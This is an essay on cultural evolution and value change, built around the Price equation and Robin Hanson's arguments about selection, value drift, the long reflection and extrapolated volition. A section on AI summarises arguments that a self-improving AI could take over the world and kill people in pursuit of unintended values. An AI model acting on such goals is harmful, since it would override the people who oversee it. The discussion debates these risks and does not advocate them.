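# Selection, Competition and Cultural Evolution as Causes of Endless Value Change

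## How values spread, and what it means to extrapolate them

Values are the things people want as ends in themselves, and the norms they hold each other to. They differ between societies and change over time. For much of recorded history most societies treated slavery as an ordinary institution, and today hardly anyone defends it. Philosophers have long argued about whether such changes are progress. A more recent debate is about what causes them and what those causes imply for the far future. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that the values of the far future will mostly be whichever ones survive and spread, and that reasoning will have little influence on them. Other writers hope that humanity can one day take as long as it needs to work out what is worth wanting, and then act on the answer.

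If Hanson is right, there may be nothing for reflection on our values to discover. People's present values would be the ones that outlasted their rivals, which a value can do without being any better. The tastes and intuitions that people use when they reflect would have the same history. This seems to be a problem for reflection if values won because their holders raised more children, but not if they won because people heard both sides and changed their minds.

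### Selection and biased transmission

Cultural evolution is change in what a population believes, values and does, as its members learn from one another and some of what they learn spreads further than the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), most researchers in the field use something like Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people get from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning. This includes values and norms, as well as recipes and religions.

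A Darwinian account of culture needs variation (people hold different values), transmission (learners come to resemble those they learned from), and causes that make some variants more common. Richerson and Boyd (2000) list several such causes in *Evolution*. Some are chance events. In a small society, all the boat-builders of one generation may happen to die young, and the skill is lost. Richerson and Boyd call this "cultural drift", but Hanson uses the phrase for change in a culture's basic norms that selection is too weak to correct. Other causes lie in people's decisions. People modify what they learned based on experience, which Richerson and Boyd call guided variation. They also choose among the available variants, which is called biased transmission. A learner may weigh the advantages and disadvantages directly, follow the majority, or copy successful people wholesale in the hope of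 picking up whatever made them successful. Persuasion by argument is also biased transmission, because the listener compares two views and adopts the one that seems better.

Natural selection is a separate item on the list. Suppose people learn to drink and drive from one another, with no gene involved. Those who do it die more often, which leaves fewer of them for others to imitate, so the habit becomes rarer without anyone deciding against it. The same process can act on whole groups. A losing group's customs can vanish even if its members survive, because the group may break up and its members may join neighbouring groups and adopt their customs.

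Some researchers don't keep these processes apart. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, describes a modelling tradition in which "cultural selection" covers the favouring of some variants over others. Sabzian (2026), in *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers*, adopts a definition that counts any situation in which people are more likely to acquire and pass on one trait than its alternative. Under this definition, a student who gives up a moral view after hearing a good lecture has taken part in cultural selection. In this wide sense, the claim that selection drives values is nearly trivial, since it amounts to saying that the values that spread are the ones that spread. Even someone who thinks values change only through reasoning could accept it. In the narrow sense, the claim is that holders of some values survive and multiply faster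 than their rivals, and fast enough to outweigh any conversions in the other direction. That is contestable, and it may well be false for a given value in a given century.

The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a related complaint in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He argued that we learn very little from hearing that some ideas are fitter than others until someone explains why they are fitter, and that the explanation will probably come from ordinary psychology. Daniel Dennett answers that people often take up ideas they neither understand nor endorse, so "selection" isn't just another word for choosing. Richerson and Boyd answer that we need the models because intuition is poor at working out what many small individual choices add up to across a population. Both are decent defences of the models, but neither turns the wide claim into a prediction about which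 values will win.

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a better argument for treating biased transmission and natural selection as one process. Natural selection shaped the human mind, so the tastes and rules of thumb by which people choose among ideas should tend to favour whatever selection would have favoured anyway. Campbell called them "vicarious selectors". On this view, biased transmission is an indirect form of natural selection, and over a long enough period it hardly matters which of them is at work. Richerson and Boyd accept much of this but point out that people without children still have imitators. A value that helps its holders into influential positions, such as teacher or priest, can therefore spread even if it leaves them with fewer children. This seems to matter here because it allows values to move a long way in a direction that survival alone would not have taken them.

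Richerson and Boyd also discuss collective decisions, which they call "Spencerian selection", a term borrowed from the sociologist Jonathan Turner. Their example is Japan after 1868, when the Meiji government set out to imitate Western institutions. Of the processes they list, this is the closest to a society deliberating about how it should live and then changing itself accordingly. They doubt that such decisions securely control cultural change in any society. They wrote that the institutions that steer liberal democracies rest on cultural values that are themselves "evolving in uncontrolled and unpredictable directions".

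### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes the difference between selection and transmission exact. Give each member of a population a number *z* for some trait and a number *w* for how many successors that member leaves. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

The left side is the change in the population's average *z* from one generation to the next, and w̄ is the average number of successors. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in *z* between a member's successors and that member, and E is the average over the whole population. The change in a trait's average is thus the sum of a selection term, for who leaves more successors, and a transmission term, for how far successors differ from their predecessors. The equation is an identity that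 holds for any population, so it can't be evidence for anyone's theory, but people who use it have to say which term they mean.

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 90 hold value A and have an average of one child each, while 10 hold value B and have an average of 1.5. If *z* is 1 for people who hold B and 0 for people who hold A, the average of *z* is B's share of the group. If all the children keep their parents' value, the next generation has 90 holders of A and 15 of B, so selection alone raises B's share from 10% to 15/105, or 14.3%. Now suppose instead that some of the B holders' children convert to A and none of the A holders' children convert to B.

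| B's children who convert to A | Selection term | Transmission term | B's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.3 points | 0 | 14.3% |
| 10% | +4.3 points | −1.4 points | 12.9% |
| 30% | +4.3 points | −4.3 points | 10.0% |

The selection term is the same in every row because B's holders always have 50% more children than their neighbours. At 30% conversion, their share of the population still does not grow.

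Over many generations, the outcome depends on the conversion rate. With no conversion, B passes half the population in the sixth generation and continues towards 100%. If a tenth convert in every generation, B rises to 70% and stops. If a third or more convert, B dies out, even though its holders still have larger families. So a value can have a permanent advantage in births and still die out or settle into a stable minority. These results assume that birth and conversion rates stay fixed, but real rates change.

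The same numbers show how the wide sense of selection counts all change as selection. So far "successors" has meant children, but it could instead mean everyone who took their value from a given person. The converts would then count as successors of A's holders. At 10% conversion, B's holders would have 1.35 successors each and A's about 1.02, the transmission term would be zero, and selection would account for the entire rise to 12.9%. At 30%, both groups would average 1.05 and selection would contribute nothing. People behave the same way under both definitions, so anyone who claims that selection will decide the future's values should say what they count as a successor.

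Births and conversion worked in opposite directions in American survey data that Wade Clark Roof and William McKinney published in 1987 and Richerson and Boyd later reprinted. Women in conservative Protestant churches averaged 2.54 births, women in liberal ones 1.97, and women with no religious preference 1.39, the fewest of any group. Yet the group with no preference had by far the largest net gain from people switching, about 156%, apparently measured against the small number raised that way. Black Protestants had the most births, at 2.62, and lost 10.7% through switching. Among people under 45, liberal Protestants gained 17.1% and conservative Protestants 4.0%. Birth rates alone would have been a bad guide to which groups were growing, though these figures are from one country several decades ago, and a religious label indicates someone's values only roughly.

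The psychologist Liane Gabora argues in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (2013) that culture evolves, but not by natural selection. Organisms don't pass on what they acquire in life, so a dog that loses its tail still has puppies with tails. Because these acquired changes are discarded, the slower effects of selection on inherited differences can show. Culture keeps acquired changes, so once somebody puts a handle on a cup, later cups can have handles too. People rework ideas whenever they think about them, and Gabora thinks the resulting changes quickly overwhelm the effects of selection among variants. Her point about speed is strong for tools and art, but less clearly right for values that parents hand down nearly intact, since people may rework those too little to overwhelm selection.

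Measurement would settle this, but little has been done. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2005) conceded that the strengths of the various forces in actual cases "are scarcely known", and that they had mostly chosen examples in which one force arguably dominated. They stressed that people are unusually active in their own evolution, since each person chooses what to adopt. But they also thought that one person's choices have little effect, as when Gandhi could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system.

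### Extrapolated volition and the long reflection

Two proposals depend on there being something for reflection to discover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, set out one of them in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a future superintelligent machine. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers might write, because they could be wrong and the mistake would be irreversible. He suggested that the machine should instead work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

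In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. His decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Harder cases require extrapolating further from the person's present self. Fred may hate Steve and want to kill him, but also wish to become someone who hates nobody. If he grew in that direction, he would be horrified by his wish to kill Steve, so the extrapolation excludes it. "Coherent" refers to agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act only where these wishes agree strongly, and to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also wanted it to keep options open where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't yet made.

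Cultural evolution enters the definition through the clause about growing up together. People's values develop through contact with other people, so Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to model that contact, including the social forces that make people kinder, rather than the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell". He added that some memetic dynamics, meaning the ways in which ideas catch on and spread, might not be worth extrapolating, and gave the pull of trashy television as his example. So the definition includes biased transmission, but people's own extrapolated wishes are supposed to determine which kinds to leave out. His explanation of the clause discusses people influencing one another but not births and deaths. On a natural reading, then, the extrapolation includes the transmission term of the Price equation and omits the selection term. Yudkowsky also believed that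 humanity's moral ideas had "improved greatly" over a few thousand years, and he wanted the machine to continue that growth. A believer in selection would dispute that description of the past.

The long reflection is a period of history rather than a calculation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord named it in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he says that once humanity's long-term potential is safe, people can take their time to consider what they truly desire and which future would best realise that potential. *what is existential security* describes the three phases of his strategy, in which humanity first reaches a state where existential risk is low and stays low, then undertakes the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, imagines a similar starting point, with extinction risk reduced to "basically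 zero", as quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Humanity would put off anything ambitious and irreversible, such as settling space, until the reflection was finished.

Its advocates differ on how long this might take. Ord has written of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill of perhaps a million. Hanson (2021) collected these figures in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* and called the proposal "spectacularly bad". People would go on having children and teaching them throughout the reflection. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and in the worked example B grew from a tenth of the population to a majority in six, with no conversion against it. Unless persuasion or some institution offset the difference in growth, the people who finished the reflection would mostly hold the values that had multiplied during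 it.

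## Hanson's case that selection will decide what the future values

Hanson's objection to the long reflection is one application of a broader argument he has made over several years on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argues that values will move very far from ours even if nobody builds advanced AI. He also argues that, with enough selection, they will move towards a single goal, having descendants. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

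### Why descendants would be "unaligned" with or without AI

People who worry about AI call a system "unaligned" when it does not want what its makers would have wanted. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson applied the word to humanity's own descendants. He reasoned in four steps:

1. Humans are culturally plastic. Anthropologists have shown in detail how widely values differ from one culture to another.
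2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track change in technology and the economy.
3. Past trends and the best theories suggest that technological and economic change will speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century.
4. So our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour.

Those descendants might arrive while some of us are still alive, and they would be more powerful than us. None of the steps depends on selection. They would work equally well if values changed at random, or if good arguments had caused every past change, so they support a forecast of large change but don't show what would cause it.

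A fiftyfold increase has precedents on Hanson's figures. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson telling Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, that the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. A few hundred years ago a doubling took 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took a quarter of a million. Growth has sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold, and another fiftyfold jump would bring the doubling time to under four months. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third. The claim that culture keeps pace with the economy has even weaker support, since checking it requires a measure of cultural change over 100,000 years, and Hanson's post offers none.

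Hanson's forecast may also require values to change faster than human generations allow. In the discussion under *On Value Drift*, Hanson's 2018 post, a reader quotes the remark, apparently Hanson's own, that most human value drift is "mediated by new humans". If that is right, values can't change much faster than people replace each other. But the 2023 post imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years would bring at today's pace. A thousand years is about 40 generations, and a decade is less than half of one. Either adults would have to change their values far more readily than they do now, or the new minds would have to be something other than human children. Hanson does expect such minds, including "ems", his name for software emulations of human brains. They would remove this difficulty, but the forecast would no longer be about ordinary human descendants.

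Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that human values had changed so much. She suggested that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, and instrumental values, which serve the core ones, and that only the instrumental ones change a lot. She wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, for example, but she would mind if she stopped caring whether she enjoyed her food. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't tell which of their values are core, for example whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse.

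This second answer is weaker than it looks, because if people can't tell which of their values are core, neither Grace nor Hanson can be sure whether the core has changed. Hanson told Mowshowitz that a visitor from the ancient world would be upset to find, among other things, that we have stopped worshipping the visitor's gods and honouring family lineages, and that we talk back to authority. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a transaction. Someone who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits, and then learned that there weren't any, could stop without wanting anything different for its own sake. Hanson's better reply was that most people don't hold their attitudes to marriage, family, nation and war as means to anything. That seems right, and Grace's distinction doesn't help with those attitudes.

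Hanson's account leaves room for some stability in what people want. Writing on Overcoming Bias in response to *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay on the damage competition does, Hanson sorted human preferences by how easily they change. Wanting to be respected and rich is robust. A liking for certain body shapes is less robust but deeply embedded, and culture can easily change what people find impressive. According to the seminar notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he also allowed that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while their laws and mission statements have changed a great deal.

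So Hanson and Grace agree that some things persist, but they disagree about how much of what matters will. Hanson pressed her with the example of music. A person might not mind if a song disappears, provided that people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears, provided that people still like music. The person might even accept the end of music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that allowed for skill and expression. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. That seems a good enough answer for one person deciding what to protect, but it means that whether our descendants will share our values depends on how abstractly we describe those values.

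### Whether drift has a limit

In *On Value Drift*, Hanson wrote that the historical trend looks like a random walk, and so "we see no obvious limit to how far values can drift". He thought human culture could already express a very wide range of values, and that genetic engineering and brain emulation would widen that range. "Drift" here means random movement, which is different from selection pushing values in some direction.

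In a random walk, each step is independent of the ones before, and after *n* steps the typical distance from the start is √*n* times the size of one step. If each generation takes one step, values will typically be 10 steps away after 100 generations and 100 steps away after 10,000. But if human nature pulls values back, so that each generation loses 1% of the distance from the start before taking its own random step, the typical distance levels off at about 7 steps.

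For a long time, though, the two processes look alike. After 50 generations, or more than a thousand years, the free walk is typically 7.1 steps from its start and the tethered one 5.6. Our measurements are so crude that the historical record could easily fit either. "No obvious limit" is therefore a fair description of what we can see, but poor evidence that there is no limit.

Several readers of the post argued that human nature does supply such a pull. One gave the prohibition of murder and the duty not to let people starve as defaults that societies return to. Another objected that humans escaped both constraints long ago. If cultural change tracks change in technology and the economy, as Hanson assumes, values should change more slowly in a society whose technology has stopped developing. One can therefore accept his account of history and still deny that values would drift arbitrarily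 far on their own.

### The comparison with AI

Hanson used this argument against people who fear AI in particular. The worst case for many of them is a single machine that suddenly "fooms" (improves itself extremely fast), takes over the world and kills everyone in pursuit of values nobody intended. In the 2023 post, he said this closely resembled the default future. The main differences were that the descendants would be machines, that change would come implausibly fast, and that one AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. In a separate essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) blamed the special fear of AI partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on fear of change.

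Hanson returned to the point in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) took them to argue that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from how it evolved or was trained. As he reads them, it would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and we likewise can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful. Most of the things those AIs might want would, on this argument, lead them to kill us.

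Hanson replied that this argument proves too much. Future humans will also have changed through selection and training, and they will be far more powerful than anyone who stays as we are, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to kill whoever is left. Some people objected that the difference is speed. Hanson answered that human culture also changes fairly fast, and that he saw no reason to measure the pace in years rather than in events that the creatures involved experience. Others objected that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, and he answered that culture makes us quite pliable.

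This last answer is the one most open to doubt. In 2023 Hanson complained that people who expected to share more values with future humans than with AIs couldn't explain much about why. But a reader of *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, Grace's post about their conversation, argues that bringing up children mostly works because the structure and growth of the human brain constrain what they learn from it, and that the same upbringing could produce something very different in another kind of learner. Anthropologists can study how much values vary among creatures with human brains, but their findings don't show how much values would vary without that constraint.

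Hanson also doubted three claims he found in the book: that joy and happiness are very rare among possible minds, that past selection or training lets us predict nothing about what a mind will want, and that all influence over a mind must come early. The second matters most for his wider argument. Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of the review, thought a taste for artificial sweetener was predictable, because a mind with limited capacity will recognise useful things by a few of their features and so respond to anything new that shares them. Erich Grunewald answered that this works for sweetener but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Hanson has to agree with Lieder to some extent, because he predicts our descendants' values from selection alone.

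### Changed circumstances and the weakness of argument

That forecast also requires selection to outweigh the other things that change values. Hanson thinks that argument, at least, has little influence. In Lantz's paraphrase of the conversation with Mowshowitz, Hanson says that people's attitudes change as their world changes, that they mostly just go along with it, and that argument is very seldom the important force. Mowshowitz said that this wasn't true of him. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise reads Hanson as thinking that competition, contingency, and economic and technological change moved values, and that rational reflection was not central. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by our values if they could reflect on them.

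Hanson's main historical example is farming. He told Grace that people once had "forager values" and then developed "farmer values" when their environment changed. Over the past few centuries we have grown rich, the pressures that made people adopt farmer values have eased, and we have partly returned to forager values. We are still extreme farmers at work, with hierarchies, authority and obedience, but at home we are more like foragers, who prefer promiscuity, democracy, travel and art.

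This account is better evidence that circumstances shape values than that selection does. Selection may well explain why farmer values spread, if societies that held them grew faster or conquered their neighbours. But the return to forager values is a different kind of change, since Hanson says only that the pressure eased, not that people with forager values had more surviving children than their neighbours. In his account, people seem to have followed older inclinations once they could.

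Hanson also told Grace that successful cultures spread by persisting, growing and being copied. Persistence and growth are selection in the narrow sense, but copying is biased transmission. People may copy a culture because they envy its wealth, admire its music or have been persuaded by someone. Even if argument has as little influence as Hanson says, it doesn't follow that survival and reproduction caused values to change.

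### Why selection would favour valuing descendants

The forecast itself appears in *On Evolved Values* (2021), also on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson called it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew. It goes as follows:

1. Natural selection favours creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants than their rivals in the long run.
2. In the environments that shaped them, creatures with brains will therefore act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and valued having many descendants.
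3. Humans do this through a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand, even though they can think in unusually abstract terms.
4. In diverse and changing environments, creatures that know they want descendants can work out how to get them more effectively than creatures that rely on such a mess.
5. So, with enough further selection, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants.

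Contraception shows why the fourth step is plausible. For most of human history, a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Once contraception let people have sex without having children, that desire was no longer enough, and someone who wanted descendants for their own sake would have noticed. Hanson thinks the prediction holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones.

"More descendants" is a simplification, since fitness is not just a count of children. Hanson acknowledged open questions about how much different descendants should count, and about whether risks that all of them share affect selection differently from risks that each runs separately. He called these "details", but the one about risk can change the result. Suppose a family line is equally likely to triple or shrink to a tenth of its size in each generation. On average it multiplies by 1.55. If each member's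 luck is separate, a large family line will grow at about that rate. If they all share the same luck, one good generation and one bad one leave the line at 30% of its original size, and a cautious line that grows by 10% every generation will eventually replace it. So selection can eliminate people who aim only for the highest expected number of descendants, and favor people who still care about having descendants but are more careful about risk.

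Hanson thinks the conclusion holds under any political system. If mobs punish people who deviate from their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who can reproduce and how, selection will favour those who gain influence over that government. Under an autocrat, it will favour those who win his approval. In every case, he says, pleasing the powerful is a way of having descendants.

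But selection acts on what people do. Someone who sincerely loves the autocrat may do just as well as someone who flatters him for the sake of future grandchildren, and will do better if the autocrat can tell them apart. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a related point about dogs, in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of Hanson's 2025 review. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they evolve as wild animals do, but breeders have made most of them meek and friendly because whoever controls reproduction decides what selection rewards. Hanson could reply that when rulers change, a creature that wants descendants will adjust to the new ruler's tastes, while one that simply loved the last ruler will not. That is a reasonable reply, but the prediction then depends on rulers changing fairly often and being poor judges of sincerity.

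He also thinks that the prediction survives if selection acts on groups. If whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, selection would favour units that value their own reproduction and that of their parts. The same should hold for a package of people and the culture they carry. This argument works if the parts of a package are always passed on together, as when children inherit both their parents' genes and their religion, but less well if the parts can separate. A celibate religious order can last for centuries by recruiting other people's children, so its rule reproduces while its members don't. Selection on the rule and selection on the members' genes then favour different values, and it is unclear whose reproduction the prediction refers to.

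Hanson gives the example of someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. He says that this person probably isn't winning the evolutionary game if the rest of the package behind those actions, such as their energy and their taste for promoting purple, is reproducing less than its rivals. Fewer people will be left to promote purple, so it will eventually stop spreading and probably decline. He says the same about building a useful bridge for everyone's benefit. If bridge-builders leave fewer successors because of the effort, there will be more bridges now but fewer people inclined to build them later. If a small group of bridge-builders leaves 10% fewer successors than everyone else in each generation, its share of the population will fall to about a third of its original level after ten generations.

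Imitators also count as successors, so the disposition to build bridges can spread even if the builders have few children. Hanson's warning applies to someone who spreads purple without spreading the wish to promote it, but not to a persuasive person whose converts convert others, at least until there is no one left to convert.

### Stopping evolution

The only way out Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over all of civilisation, and it would work only until we met "grabby" aliens, his term for civilisations that expand through space and take over what they find. He thinks a civilisation that stood still in a changing universe would also be in serious danger of rot, clinging to its old values while its influence declined. He added in his reply to Alexander that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy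 for systems that decay or destroy themselves.

No world government has ever existed to test this. The evidence comes from smaller systems, which had rivals to replace them when they failed, so we can infer little from it about how quickly a world government would decay or whether it could learn to repair itself. Hanson's position is more persuasive as a claim about risk, because a single global system that began to decay would have no rival to replace it.

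Grace asked Hanson about a middle course, in which humanity delays change to gain more control over future values. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson thought this was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He said that if people in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. A reader of Grace's post objected that a delay of more than ten years is small beside the billion years Hanson has in mind, and that it would be worth learning to judge which directions of change are desirable before allowing much change. Hanson worries that the delay would become permanent and that humanity would never leave the solar system.

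He also doesn't think the alternative is so bad. Replying to Alexander, he wrote that he could accept "modest 'value drift'" through competition, such as descendants who communicate mostly by text and lose much of their interest in music, while still enjoying other arts. He added that once descendants value reproduction directly, they will never need to change their values again. Calling such drift modest is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, in which a concern for descendants replaces every human end, a much larger change than losing music. A partial answer appears in a note he added to *On Evolved Values*, where he wrote that selection may have many possible equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other things people want. He thought the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain.

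Carlsmith draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same premises. If future humans, left to themselves, would create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection, that seems to be a reason for anyone who cares how the future goes to exert more control over it. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancients didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process produced them, including people who wanted to maximise suffering. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had left us free. They might well be, if Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong. But that would be a case of reason changing values, and Hanson thinks reason plays only a small part in how values change.

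The prediction in *On Evolved Values* applies only where there is "sufficient selection". Hanson said on The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition would probably remain strong, and that it was among the most robust guides to what strange future worlds would be like. He has since become worried about cultural drift in present-day societies, where he thinks selection is now too weak. According to the description of The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson* episode, he warned that our world order is likely to collapse and that a more adaptive successor will replace it. In a later comment on Overcoming Bias, he was "a bit more optimistic" about solving the problem if ems or broadly human-level AI arrive before our civilisation falls.

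## Hanson's case that values drift when selection is weak

Since 2024 Hanson has argued that selection among cultures is now too weak to keep their values adaptive, meaning good at helping a culture and its members survive and multiply. He made the case in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an April 2024 essay in the magazine Quillette, and discussed it on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). He told Rutt that people hesitate to replace a phone system or redesign a legislature because so much else depends on it. Even more depends on a society's basic values, he argued, yet modern societies change those eagerly, and whoever wins the fight over a change then explains why everyone should be glad of it.

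### The Dream Time

Hanson had come close to this idea in 2009, in *This is the Dream Time*, an essay about how our distant descendants will remember us. He expected them to spread through space, split into many local cultures and live near subsistence. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible with the 10^70 atoms of our galaxy that people could reach by then. Population can keep growing until it catches up with income, as long as some groups keep having large families and no central power stops them. People that poor can't survive many serious mistakes, so their behaviour would mostly suit their circumstances, as our hunting ancestors' behaviour did.

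Hanson saw our own era as the exception, because wealth protects people from their mistakes, so that "we can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs". He also thought that people evolved to spend more on leisure, medicine, charity and morals in good times, and that professional storytellers now shape ideals far more skilfully than campfire storytellers could. He called the era a "dreamtime", after the Aboriginal Australian term, and expected it to be brief.

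Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, he asked how he had come so close to his later view without reaching it. He had seen that variety and selection had fallen, but not that cultures had started changing faster from within. He also hadn't considered how the effects would build up during the dreamtime, or how painful it might be to make selection strong again. In the 2009 essay he described maladaptive values as a peculiarity of a rich age, and he later argued that they get worse for as long as that age lasts.

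### Four conditions for an adaptive culture

Hanson thinks that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying useful behaviour from each other. Copying keeps cultures adaptive only if there are many cultures, selection among them is strong, their surroundings don't change too fast, and their norms don't change too fast from within. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which lived close to subsistence and were exposed to epidemics and invasion. They often made mistakes, but those that made many lost out to their neighbours.

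He believes modernity has made all four conditions worse. Nation states used schools, taxes and trade to merge peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and over the last century the world's elites have been merging into a single culture. Cultures rarely die because of wealth, health and peace. Technology keeps changing people's surroundings, and societies treat the activists who change their norms as heroes.

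Hanson's evidence for a global elite culture is mostly anecdotal. When Covid appeared, health experts gave their usual advice, but within a month or two elites around the world had settled on a different plan, which almost every country followed. Only Iran, he says, allows people to sell their organs. Many people he knew expected China to use genetic engineering to raise children's intelligence, and it hasn't done so on any large scale. Rutt objected that China, the Islamic world and the West still differ a great deal over sex roles and over religion and the state. Hanson granted that there are many differences but thought 150 independent countries should produce more. He also set aside the enormous variety in music, food and clothes, because people who like the same music don't share much else. He wants variety in marriage, schooling, work and gender roles. His examples show that countries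 copy each other's rules, but he picked them because they fit, and a count across many kinds of law would be better evidence.

The Price equation shows why variety matters so much to Hanson. If the members of the population are whole cultures, the selection term depends on differences between them. With a single world culture there would be no differences, so the term would be zero however harsh life became.

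Hanson thinks only some parts of culture drift. In *Macro Cultural Debt* he divides modern life into "system" and "soul". In system areas such as phone making, companies compete on price, weight and battery life, so selection is intense and products improve quickly. In soul areas such as friendship, parenting, art and voting, people choose by feel, and no comparable test weeds out bad choices. He thinks that people in the soul areas made only small adjustments to new technology until about 1900, when they gave up on the old styles and began to seek change eagerly. In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering* he also points out that people can judge a new way to fish much sooner than a new norm about family or death. He argues that a culture that sees its problems too late has to change more slowly, but he thinks ours has sped up.

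### An illustrative model

A simple model, which is only an illustration and not Hanson's own, shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a norm can be placed on a line, such as the age at which people expect to marry, and that one point on the line is the adaptive value. In each generation selection removes a fraction *k* of the norm's distance from that point, and then the norm takes a random step with variance σ². Once the variance *V* of the distance has settled, it satisfies *V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + σ², which gives

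*V* = σ² / (2*k* − *k*²)

| Strength of selection, *k* | Long-run variance | Typical distance from the adaptive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3σ² | 2.3 steps |
| 0.01 | 50σ² | 7.1 steps |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

Selection now pulls the random walk back, as human nature did before, and the arithmetic is the same. Making selection ten times weaker eventually roughly triples the typical distance, but the increase is slow. If *k* fell from 0.1 to 0.01 today, the typical distance would rise from 2.3 steps to 3.1 after five generations and 3.7 after ten. A society could last more than a century without much visible harm, which fits Hanson's view that weak selection causes little trouble for a while. Faster internal change means larger steps, and doubling the step size doubles the long-run distance.

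Changing surroundings can do more damage than random steps. If the adaptive value moves one step in the same direction every generation, the norm eventually trails it by an average of 1/*k* steps, which is 10 steps when *k* is 0.1 and 100 when *k* is 0.01. A culture that kept its norms fixed would fall further behind every generation. These values of *k* are invented, and it isn't obvious how to measure the real one.

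### The comparison with firms

Hanson looks at firms for evidence about how cultures change when left to themselves, because there are many firms and they die often. The United States has about 100,000 with more than 100 employees. He says that most innovation in industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and little from firms improving. Inside a firm the culture usually decays, even though its managers can dismiss almost anyone and would make a fortune by preventing it. In *Pay Pariah Cults?* he writes that attempts to reform a corporate culture take five years and fail two-thirds of the time. He thinks this explains why firms last only about two decades on average in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

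Rutt had run two such turnarounds. In one he replaced 100 of the 110 employees, and three years later the company had 400 people. Traces of the old culture remained, because the old staff had overlapped with the first recruits, who picked up some of their habits and passed them on.

This is fairly good evidence that cultures are hard to steer, because managers have more power over a firm than politicians have over a nation, more to gain from success and fewer people to manage, and they still mostly fail. It is weaker evidence that cultures tend to get worse. Most new firms fail early, so those that last ten years had an unusually good culture or unusual luck, and many would become more ordinary afterwards even if good changes were as common as bad ones. Hanson can accept this, because he thinks the cultures we inherited also survived harsh selection. But leaving the index is a poor measure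 of decay, since a firm can also leave because another firm buys it or its product becomes obsolete.

### Falling fertility as the main symptom

Hanson used to treat falling birth rates as a separate problem. He told Rutt that he was shocked to realise they were a symptom of something deeper and harder to fix. People richer than any of their ancestors are having too few children to replace themselves, which is a very clear case of maladaptive behaviour. Birth rates are also falling across most of the world at the same time, which he takes as a sign that countries now share much of their culture. The Mormons were once a distinct people with their own family customs. In the twentieth century their church decided to bring them closer to other Americans, and their birth rate has since fallen as everyone else's did, but later.

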